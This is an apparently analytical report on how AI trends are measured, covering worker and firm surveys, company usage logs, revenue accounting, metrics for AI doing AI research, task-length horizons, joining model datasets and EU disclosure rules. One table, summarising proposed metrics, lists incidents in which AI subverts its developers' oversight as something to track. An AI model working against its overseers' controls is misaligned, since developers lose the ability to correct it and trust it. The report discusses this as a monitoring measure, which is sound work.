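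Comparisons over time also need comparable surveys. Eurostat's data for firms are comparable from 2021 to 2025, when the share using AI rose from 7.7% to 20.0%, with almost all of the growth after 2023. There is no equally good series for European workers. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found that 12% used generative AI at work in 2024, based on face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. The 32% for early 2026 came from online panels in six mostly richer countries, so the difference overstates the growth by an unknown amount.

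For the BTOS, the simplest safe option is to plot results from the two wordings as separate lines with a gap between them. Benaich and Poleg both keep the two series separate. Even comparing growth rates across the gap is risky. The old series grew by 68% in its last full year, while the new one grew by about 10% in its first five months. Adoption may have slowed, or use in marketing and administration may have been growing more slowly than use in production all along.

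To get one continuous series, a researcher could multiply the old figures by the size of the jump, about 1.8. This would raise the early 2024 figure from 4.6% to 8.3%. But the factor was about 1.5 in professional services and 2.6 in manufacturing, and using those gives estimates from 7% to 12%. The factor may also have been different in 2024, when firms used AI for other things. The special BTOS questions could help a little because they ask about 15 business functions, including production, but firms may answer a list differently from a direct question.

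The Census Bureau could have linked the old and new figures more accurately by asking both questions for a few rounds before dropping the old one, each to a random half of its sample. With about 10,000 answers to each question, it could have measured the eight-point difference to within roughly one point either way, or somewhat less precisely after weighting. Several rounds would also have given separate adjustment factors for the larger industries and for small and large firms. The bureau could still bring back the old question for part of the sample, but the results would show the effect of the wording now rather than in 2025.

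## Figures that only AI companies hold

AI companies can use their own records to look up whether firms use AI, while the Census Bureau has to ask the firms. The records also show what customers ask for, what they pay and how much of the company's own research AI is doing. Outsiders see only what the companies publish, usually after staff have sorted and summarised it.

### How conversations become statistics

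Anthropic publishes an index of how people use its Claude models. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, present the third edition, which covers August 2025. Anthropic produces it in four steps:

1. It samples conversations from the free and Pro versions of its Claude.ai chatbot, one million of them for the analysis by country.
2. A Claude model matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations and the tasks they involve. The model also judges whether the user handed the task over (automation) or worked through it with Claude (augmentation).
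3. To protect privacy, Anthropic publishes totals by task and place without the conversations themselves.
4. It groups the tasks by occupation. For each country, it divides the share of conversations by the share of people aged 15 to 64, so a score above 1 means more use than the population would predict.

The second step can change the results even when users behave the same. Anthropic replaced the sorting model between the second and third editions, then ran the old model on the new data as a check. Automation made up 45% of conversations with the old model and 49% with the new one. Appel and colleagues describe the third edition as the first in which automation exceeded augmentation, which might not have been true with the old model. The check was still good practice, and the Census Bureau could have used a similar overlap when it reworded its question.

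Some O*NET tasks are also nearly identical, such as two that concern modifying software to correct errors. Between editions, one rose from 2.5% to 3.8% of conversations while the other fell from 4.8% to 2.7%. Their combined share fell by less than a percentage point, so most of the movement probably came from the model assigning a different label to the same kind of request. The labels also describe the task and not the person, so a student's request for help with a program counts towards computer occupations.

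The index reports each type of task as a share of conversations, so a share can fall while use grows. Business and financial tasks fell from 6% of conversations to 3% in eight months. If the total number of conversations more than doubled in that time, people were using Claude for these tasks more than before. The conversations are private, so outsiders can't re-sort them into different categories.

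OpenAI has studied its logs in a similar way. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analyses how people use Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing coding and other work to AI agents. It uses an automated pipeline to compare people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own staff. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for work, so ChatGPT's logs alone could have given the false impression that staff were giving up AI.

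Johnston and colleagues also find that the share of individual users who asked for at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in 2026. Task length is the estimated time an experienced person would need. This share depends partly on how often people use the tool. If one request in a thousand is that long, someone who makes 10 requests has a 1% chance of making at least one long request, and someone who makes 100 has a chance of almost 10%. Some of the rise may therefore come from people using Codex more, without any change in the kind of work they give it.

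### From one company's customers to a whole country

The United States accounted for 21.6% of the Claude conversations, India for 7.2% and Brazil for 3.7%. Israel had the highest use relative to its working-age population, with a score of 7, while India scored 0.27. India's figures imply that it has about 27% of the working-age population in the calculation (7.2% divided by 0.27), but it has under a fifth of the world's. Anthropic must have left out some populous countries, presumably including China, where it doesn't offer Claude.

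A low score can mean that people in a country use little AI, or that they prefer another company's chatbot. The scores are also relative, so if use doubled everywhere, they would all stay the same. Claude.ai doesn't represent all of Anthropic's customers. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, 77% of use was automation, compared with about half on Claude.ai.

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used any company's AI product during a given period. It starts with anonymised data from its own products and adjusts them for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. The 2026 AI Index uses Microsoft's estimate for the United States in the second half of 2025, which was 28.3%.

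The adjustments strongly affect the estimate. Suppose a country has 100 million people of working age, and Microsoft can see 10 million of them using AI. Its estimate would be 25% if it assumes that it sees 40% of all users, but 20% if it assumes that it sees 50%. People who use AI only on a phone are especially hard to account for. In the Real-Time Population Survey, about half of American adults said they used generative AI outside work, far above Microsoft's 28.3%. The difference in age groups is too small to explain the gap. Either Microsoft's method misses many users or the survey's online panel includes too many of them, and quite possibly both.

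Usage logs are better than surveys at showing what a company's customers do, because they don't rely on people's memories, but they are poor at showing how many people use AI. If a million people switch from ChatGPT to Claude, Anthropic's logs will show growth even though no one new has started using AI. Adding the two companies' user counts would count anyone who has an account with each twice. People who run open-weight models on their own computers don't appear in either company's logs.

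### Whose revenue is it?

Revenue figures may not be comparable between AI companies, because companies can differ on what they count as their own revenue. They often quote annualised revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. In October, Axios reported that it was about $50 billion. The higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, which is how Anthropic counts its own partner sales.

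Suppose a company sells $45 billion of AI directly, and a cloud partner sells another $25 billion of the company's AI and passes 20% of that to the company. The company's revenue is $50 billion if it counts only what it receives, and $70 billion if it counts everything customers paid. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on the contract and on what an analyst wants to know. The first figure is closer to what the company can spend, and the second to what customers spend on its models. Switching from the first rule to the second partway through a series would make revenue appear to grow by 40% in this example, even if sales stayed the same.

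The rules also have to match when analysts combine figures from several companies. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd explains that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

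Suppose one company has $10 billion of revenue that grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has $1 billion that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed. If the smaller company counts partner sales in full and so reports $2 billion, combined growth in the first year rises to 4.6-fold, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Mixing accounting rules can therefore distort the growth rate as well as the total.

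### Measuring how much AI research AI does

Companies now use AI to build better AI, and many people want to know how much this speeds up the companies' research. Benchmarks give only indirect evidence, because they test what models can do rather than what models actually do inside a company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. The table shows most of them and how much effort each would take to collect.

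| Metric | What it would reveal | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work, and whether it is better at safety research or at making models more capable | Low |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | The same, under controlled conditions | High |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | Low |
| Researchers' use of time | Which work people still do themselves | Moderate |
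| Headcount, use of compute, and capital's share of spending | Whether research relies less on people and more on machines | Low |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | How much control people have handed over | Low |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | What AI can do without asking | Low |
| Incidents in which AI subverts oversight | How often AI works against its developers' controls | Moderate |
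| Reviews of past oversight | How many AI errors people missed | Highest |

Chan and colleagues intend the metrics to be used together. Greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions might be harmless by itself, but would be worrying if defects in AI-generated research were also rising. Outsiders can estimate headcount and compute from public sources. For some of the other metrics, including incidents and capital's share of spending, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

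Metrics that are easy to collect, such as staff surveys, are not always informative. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people have trouble answering such questions accurately. OpenAI has since asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, which shows that they value the agents highly, although the trade was hypothetical.

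### What the companies have published

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic released its own metrics in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic chose compute as a metric partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs.

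The share of research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and attracted more attention than any other figure. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights the tasks by how long they would take people, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

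A cut-off at "most of the task" can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a quarter of all work consists of tasks in which Claude's part rises from 40% to 60%. The share of work that Claude leads goes from zero to 25%, but the share it does rises by only five percentage points. The 26% is still notable, but it doesn't mean that Claude's contribution grew more than 26-fold in six months.

OpenAI had published its first figures 11 days earlier. *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The figure measures how long the agents ran. OpenAI counts eight hours as a workday, so an agent that runs around the clock fills three workdays a day, and 3.1 is about the same as one agent running day and night for each person at work. Fortune (2026) described the figure as more than three days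 of "research output" for each day that people worked, but it doesn't measure what the agents produced.

OpenAI also expresses agent use in dollars. The median researcher used more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. These amounts are based on the list prices that outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs may be very different. Switching to a more expensive model would also raise the amounts, even if researchers asked for the same work. A headline in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers to top researchers' "compute bills" of $23,000 a day, which makes use valued at list prices sound like money OpenAI spent.

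Counts of code can overstate how much AI speeds up research. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million work events from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. A company could therefore report a huge increase in code while its research sped up much less. OpenAI makes a similar point, and adds that its researchers now run more experiments partly because they have more compute.

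The most informative figures are those on whether the agents succeed. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge the outcome of each task and estimate how long a person would have needed. Its November update gave these results for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

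Some of the rise may come from researchers giving agents different tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If monitoring went from 10% to 40% of a mix of these two tasks, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents didn't improve. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the rates for a fixed mix of tasks.

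### The dispute over task length

Naam bases the case against extrapolated time horizons on OpenAI's figures and similar ones that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These two ratios compare similar models, whereas Naam's much larger ratio of 133 uses the best model from any company on 1 September.

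OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. METR's kind of curve can be drawn through the two rates for each month, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 39 minutes). It gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply for OpenAI, so Naam seems to have read the data correctly. But the choice of 80% matters a lot, because someone could use the same table to show either fast or slow progress. At 50%, the internal horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling every five months, while at 80% it hardly grew.

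The gap between the internal and extrapolated horizons is also smaller at 50%. Converting GPT-6 Astra's index scores as described earlier gives a 50% horizon of 21 to 32 hours. If Astra did most of the October work, that is still roughly 9 to 14 times the internal figure, instead of 33 times.

With only two bands, the 80% horizon is also very uncertain. If the classifier were wrong by three percentage points in each band, in opposite directions, the October result could be as low as under a minute or as high as 42 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between about one and three hours. Success rates for short tasks would make the 80% figure much more precise.

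The two kinds of horizon also measure different things. METR mostly times people who are new to the task, while OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a person would take. If that estimate is for a researcher who knows the company's code, it will be shorter for the same task. For example, if newcomers need three times as long, a 12-minute task would count as 36 minutes on METR's scale, and the ratio of 33 would fall to 11.

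Failure also means something different. METR picks tasks with a known way to succeed, but some of the requests that researchers make at work may be impossible. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible, the agents' 80% horizon on the others would be about 34 minutes, twice the figure in the table. Researchers may also step in because they have changed their minds, and the task then no longer counts as completed without help. In the six months before September, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents completed more than 70% of such tasks, counting those where they had help.

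Other differences make OpenAI's agents look better than they are. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they probably avoid those that agents do badly. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine, and these may include many of the messiest ones.

Naam is right that an extrapolated horizon shouldn't be read as the length of research task that a company can delegate without supervision. The internal data are much better evidence of that. But the factor of 33 combines a gap in real ability with differences in timing, tasks, help and the chosen success rate. To separate them, OpenAI could time its own researchers on a sample of real tasks and give the same tasks to agents working alone.

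### Data that companies choose to release

A company can publish the metrics that suit it and withhold the others. OpenAI had aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and its September post announced that it had met this goal according to its own measurements. Anthropic's chief executive was calling for slower AI development, and evidence that AI is speeding up research supports that call. Both facts are reasons for someone else to check the companies' numbers, though neither makes the numbers wrong.

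METR has done this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia's summary of the findings gives the historical period as March 2024 to October 2025 and adds that METR would not be surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3. METR thinks AI's help explains most of the speed-up. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits the restriction to clearly defined tasks, where progress may be faster than in the rest of research.

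Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, to say that Anthropic had made cuts and to describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know the public evidence is incomplete, which they usually can't tell from a company's own post. They still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and METR reports that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations.

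Even so, the companies have released some unflattering findings. OpenAI published the 25% success rate for one of its core programming tasks, and The Rundown AI reports that people interviewed for its November update complained of "AI slop" and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Such admissions are more convincing than success stories because the company had less reason to make them. METR could criticize the staff survey, and Naam the forecasts, only because Anthropic and OpenAI had published something to examine.

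In November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) responded in December with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that AI companies rarely share such data. Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and it remains informative after benchmark scores reach their ceiling, but it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Comparing the two companies' curves also requires knowing what text each one used for the test, since the same model will have a lower loss on predictable text than on difficult text.

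## What happens when the datasets are joined

Answering most questions about AI trends requires two datasets. To study how capability grows with training compute, an analyst takes compute from one database and test scores from another, then matches the models. This is called a join, and it keeps only the models that have a value in both. Epoch AI has a compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, its Capabilities Index (ECI) covers 264 models. Joining the two therefore yields at most 264 models, and fewer if any of those lack a compute figure or can't be matched.

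### Matching the names

Epoch AI identifies each model by its best-known name, but other collections may use a different one. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) had to match models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, with those on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The researchers removed provider names and compared the letters and numbers that remained. They then accepted names that differed only in their date, and checked the remaining heavily used models by hand. They did not use software that matches similar-looking names, because a wrong match would pair one model's usage with another's abilities.

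Of the 408 models, 213 were matched, and these accounted for 71.3% of the tokens. The estimate counts all unmatched usage as outside the top models, so the true share of usage near the frontier could be up to 29 percentage points higher.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) matches names on a larger scale, for about 102,000 published test results. Its software standardises capital letters and punctuation, looks up each name in a table of known variants, and tries again after removing a few common endings. Names that still don't match go to a person. In a hand-checked sample, the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. A result is matched correctly only if all three are right. If the errors were independent and equally common across results, about 66% of results would be matched correctly.

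Wrong matches can look like disagreements between testers. *Evaluation Cards* lists MMLU-Pro scores from two organisations for "Llama 3.2", 20.9% and 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the scores may belong to different models.

Another difficulty is that many models have reasoning settings, which let users choose how long the model works on an answer. For the ECI, Epoch AI takes a model's best score on each benchmark across all settings. Suppose a model scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in programming at high effort, but 75% and 65% at medium effort. The index would use 80% and 65%, although no single setting achieved both. This is reasonable for measuring the most a model can do, but an analyst can't join the result to a price or token count, because those apply to a single setting.

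### Same name, different system

Records with the same model name can still describe different versions, because companies often change what a name refers to. An alias is a name that points to whichever version the company currently recommends, while a snapshot is one fixed version, usually with a date in its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that let other software use their models. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias pointed to.

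DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. An analyst could join a test score from May 2024 with a price from December 2025 under that name, and the match would look exact even though the two figures describe different models.

Abraham and Bucknall also found that no company disclosed which snapshot its consumer chatbot used, so researchers can't precisely match a chatbot's usage logs with scores from tests of a dated snapshot. Even company safety reports can be hard to match. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" without specifying which dated snapshot its staff tested.

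Companies can also change a system without changing the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months by checking the probabilities each gave to possible next tokens. It found 37 suspected unannounced changes across 29 of them. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. Anyone can keep a fixed copy of such a model, but the company that hosts it may alter the numerical precision or the software.

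Dated names don't fully solve this problem. OpenAI attaches a code to its answers that identifies the configuration behind them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, recorded this code 69,600 times over two months for six model names. None of the names, including the dated ones, kept a stable configuration. A new code may reflect routine maintenance rather than a change in the model's answers, and outsiders can't tell which.

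### What an identifier would have to record

A persistent identifier is a label that always refers to the same thing. One label per model isn't enough, because compute belongs to a training run, while a test score belongs to a particular system at a particular time. Ristea and Mavroudis list the parts of a hosted system that can affect its behaviour, and these suggest three linked levels:

| Level | What to record | Data that belong here |
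|---|---|---|
| Training run | Developer, base model, dates of training | Compute, cost, electricity |
| Released version | Snapshot name, fingerprint of the parameters, release date | Licence, downloads |
| System in use | Host, numerical precision, reasoning setting, token limit, hidden instructions, tools, safety filters, software, dates | Scores, prices, usage |

The record would also need a list of aliases, with the dates on which each one began and stopped pointing to a version.

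The fingerprint in the middle row is a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. Hashes already identify some open-weight models. Hugging Face's leaderboard for them identified each entry by a hash and its numerical precision, and the hosting company Replicate lets users request a model by its hash. A developer of a closed model could publish a hash without revealing the model, but customers couldn't check that their answers came from that file. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that hardware in the data centre could certify what is running, or that outsiders could repeatedly test how the system responds. Certification needs the company's cooperation, and testing can miss changes that don't affect the responses to the test questions.

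### An audit of what can be joined

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, but found that too few systems had the necessary records and audited the data instead. The audit uses evidence up to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 systems and 144 dated events: 62 releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 other events, such as corrections and changes of method. Costa chose the systems for their importance and for the records they had, and names four that the audit leaves out. Because the systems are a selected sample rather than a census, the audit's percentages don't apply to AI models in general.

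The main question was how many systems had both a training compute figure and a METR time horizon. Costa's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Compute known | Compute missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon measured | 7 closed | 19 closed |
| No time horizon | 35 open-weight, 1 closed | None |

Every system had at least one of the two figures, but only seven had both. If the gaps were unrelated, about 18 systems would have had both (43 × 26 ÷ 62). The overlap is smaller because METR's measurements in the sample cover only closed systems, and compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems. These included every closed system from 2026, so the seven systems with both figures are all older.

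Costa draws a line through the points for seven models, but only to describe them. The newer models may also have had better data, better methods or more time to reason, and seven cases are too few to separate those effects from the effect of compute.

### When the largest models are missing

Compute figures are what statisticians call "missing not at random", because whether a figure is missing depends on its value or on the kind of thing measured. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training runs used, while the models that Epoch AI thinks used the most compute came from the developers who disclosed least about it.

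An invented example shows how this distorts a trend. Suppose the largest model in the world uses 10²⁵ FLOP at first and 5 × 10²⁶ three years later, but the largest model with a disclosed figure reaches only 5 × 10²⁵:

- true growth: 50-fold in three years, or 3.7-fold a year
- growth in the disclosed data: 5-fold in three years, or 1.7-fold a year

Collecting more small models would not help, since none of them would change the top of the chart.

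The error carries over into estimates of the gain from better methods. These estimates divide the total gain by the growth in compute, so undisclosed compute is counted as progress in methods. If the total gain were 500-fold, dividing by the true growth would give a tenfold gain from better methods, or 2.2-fold a year, while dividing by the disclosed growth would give a hundredfold gain, or 4.6-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year, although differences in definition and period may explain much of that range.

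Using only models with both figures avoids this mistake but can still give wrong results. If companies hide compute only for very large runs, the estimated relationship between compute and scores can still be correct up to the size at which disclosure stops. If they also hide compute when a new method has worked unusually well, the remaining models will be the less efficient ones, and the estimate will be wrong even for smaller runs.

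Even when compute isn't involved, a join can change a result by dropping records that don't match. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how quickly advances at the frontier reduce demand for an existing model. The estimated rate was 2.78 log points a year for all model versions in its data. For the 93 versions it could match to both Epoch AI's ECI and usage data, the rate was 2.27 with the paper's own measure of capability and 2.34 with the ECI. Losing the unmatched versions lowered the rate by 16% to 18%, while switching measures changed it by 3%.

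### Many publications, few sources

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative events (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa measured this concentration by squaring each source's share and adding the results, which gave 0.542. METR alone accounts for about 0.54 of that total. Dividing 1 by 0.542 gives 1.85, so the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally large sources, although 16 sources appear in the data.

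Fifty-two results depend on METR's measurements, so a fault in METR's tasks could skew those results in the same direction. This dependence isn't evidence that METR's results are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian checked METR's statistics thoroughly, but they used METR's own data, so their work can't reveal a fault in the original measurements. Comparing METR's horizons with the ECI isn't an independent test either, because the horizons are one of the index's 59 benchmarks.

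Compute data are similarly concentrated. Stanford HAI, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, and the chart of training compute in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) all rely on Epoch AI's database. Similar growth in all three therefore counts as only one estimate. If that estimate has an error of 20%, averaging the three copies leaves the error at 20%, whereas averaging three independent estimates with random errors of that size would reduce it to about 12%.

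### What the remedies cost

Analysts can fill each gap with plausible values, based for instance on a company's chips and spending, and repeat the analysis with many different sets of values to see how much the answer varies. This uses more of the evidence than dropping incomplete records, but it requires an assumption about how undisclosed models differ from disclosed ones, which analysts can't test with the available data.

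Reporting a range requires fewer assumptions. In the invented example, an analyst might suppose that the largest hidden run used between one and 20 times as much compute as the largest disclosed one. Growth would then be between 1.7-fold and 4.6-fold a year. This range includes the true value of 3.7, but it is too wide to show whether growth has slowed. It may also be useless to a reader who needs one number for a forecast.

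Dated snapshots of the data are easy to keep. Our World in Data archives old copies of its charts, such as the April 2026 version of *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026), so readers can see the data that was available to an analyst at the time. Snapshots matter for definitions as well as numbers, because definitions also change. Epoch AI, for example, redefined its confidence grades in June 2024. Snapshots also preserve mistakes, so each one needs a link to later corrections. They can't restore access to a closed model that its developer has withdrawn.

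Independent repeat measurement is the strongest remedy but also the most expensive. A second group would need its own tasks, because any faults in METR's tasks would affect the new results too. Timing four people on each of 20 week-long tasks would take 80 weeks of skilled work before anyone tested a model. Repeat measurement also faces legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

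An easier first step would be for METR to test more open-weight models. Costa's sample includes 35 that have known compute but no time horizon, and measuring even ten of them would more than double the number of complete records without any new disclosure. The results would be less informative about the leading closed models, whose developers may use different methods.

### Testing a result about compute and capability

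Some researchers reach firm conclusions despite these gaps. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, joined compute with MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They conclude that greater training compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. Their formula is:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

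The slope of 0.79 means ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to about 69%. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer term captures a company's own advantages.

The frontier comparison is between Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. That is a rise of 2.5 on the scale used on the left-hand side of the formula. Compute is estimated at 10^23.9 FLOP for Llama 2 and 10^27.6 for GPT-4.5, so it contributes 0.79 × 3.7, or 2.9, which is more than the whole rise. The numbers fit only if GPT-4.5 is unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model.

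OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute. Mertens and colleagues rely for such models on LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes estimates, and acknowledge that these are very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 60 times Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵. The slope is uncertain too. When they use only large models from major developers, it falls from 0.79 to 0.47. Combining these alternatives gives very different answers for how much of the rise compute explains:

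| Compute estimate for GPT-4.5 | Slope 0.79 | Slope 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| LifeArchitect.AI | 115% | 68% |
| Epoch AI | 59% | 35% |

These shares are approximate, because new compute figures would also change the slopes a little. GPT-4.5 no longer looks inefficient with Epoch AI's estimate, but Epoch AI inferred that estimate from test scores, so it isn't a neutral check.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models that depended on LifeArchitect.AI, and compute remained the main source of progress at the frontier. This supports the finding for the remaining models, but the repeated analysis leaves out the large closed models that the question is mostly about. The sample of 809 models is also less varied than its size suggests, because 770 models on the leaderboard they used share the training data counts of only 211 base models.

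The formula also assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs by the same factor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites evidence that progress in methods has mostly favoured large runs. If so, the formula may attribute to compute alone gains that needed both compute and new methods. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because the data didn't include the compute these models used while answering. Adding them made compute less dominant, though still the largest factor.

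Compute was probably the biggest single cause of progress at the frontier in those years. Even its lowest share in the table, 35%, is slightly higher than the 31% for field-wide improvements in methods. But the data don't support a figure as precise as 80% to 90%, and the finding may not hold for the reasoning models that now lead.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares the growth of OpenAI's total research compute with the growth of METR's time horizons, which avoids matching individual models. It estimates each year's compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. In the paper's theory, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of horizons. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, the paper projected that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of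 2029 if the past trend continued.

Two quantities that each grow at a steady rate always look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. The argument therefore rests on the theory and on a small test with two open-weight model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. One common slope fitted the 30 data points well, although gains levelled off for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues call this evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

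They also assume that final training runs take a constant share of research compute. Epoch AI found that this share differs between companies, and it probably fell at OpenAI in 2025, when research spending nearly doubled but GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Their other main assumption is that horizons double every seven months, but in METR's data they have doubled every 89 days since 2024. Unless compute growth sped up by a similar factor, horizons have been growing faster than the theory allows, and the projected dates are probably too late.

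## Disclosure rules and shared reporting formats

Regulators can already obtain some of the numbers that public databases lack. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to document how they train general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. But developers give most of the numbers only to officials, not the public, so the law has so far added little to the data used to track trends.

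### What the EU collects

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office (the Commission body that enforces these rules) or a national authority on request. Annex XI of the EU AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the required contents, including the number of operations used in training, the training time and the energy consumed. A model database could record all three. The energy figures would need care, because a developer that doesn't know its energy use may estimate it from compute, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Such estimates would make energy and compute appear closely related, regardless of how much energy the chips actually used.

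Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP face a stricter rule because the Act presumes they pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks for the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a description of the method. Such an estimate would be better than almost any in Epoch AI's database. Because companies plan their chip use in advance, the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main training run starts, so a database that copied the number would have to record whether it was a plan or a final total.

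The public gets much less information. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons says the summary includes a list of the websites that supplied the most data. The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. A complete list could settle many of the 22 cases in which Epoch AI couldn't tell whether a model had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. It wouldn't settle all of them, because the Commission can list a model below that threshold for other reasons, and a developer can argue that a model above it shouldn't be listed.

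Matching the list to a database would also take work, because the guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 would therefore share one EU record, though they have different names and test scores.

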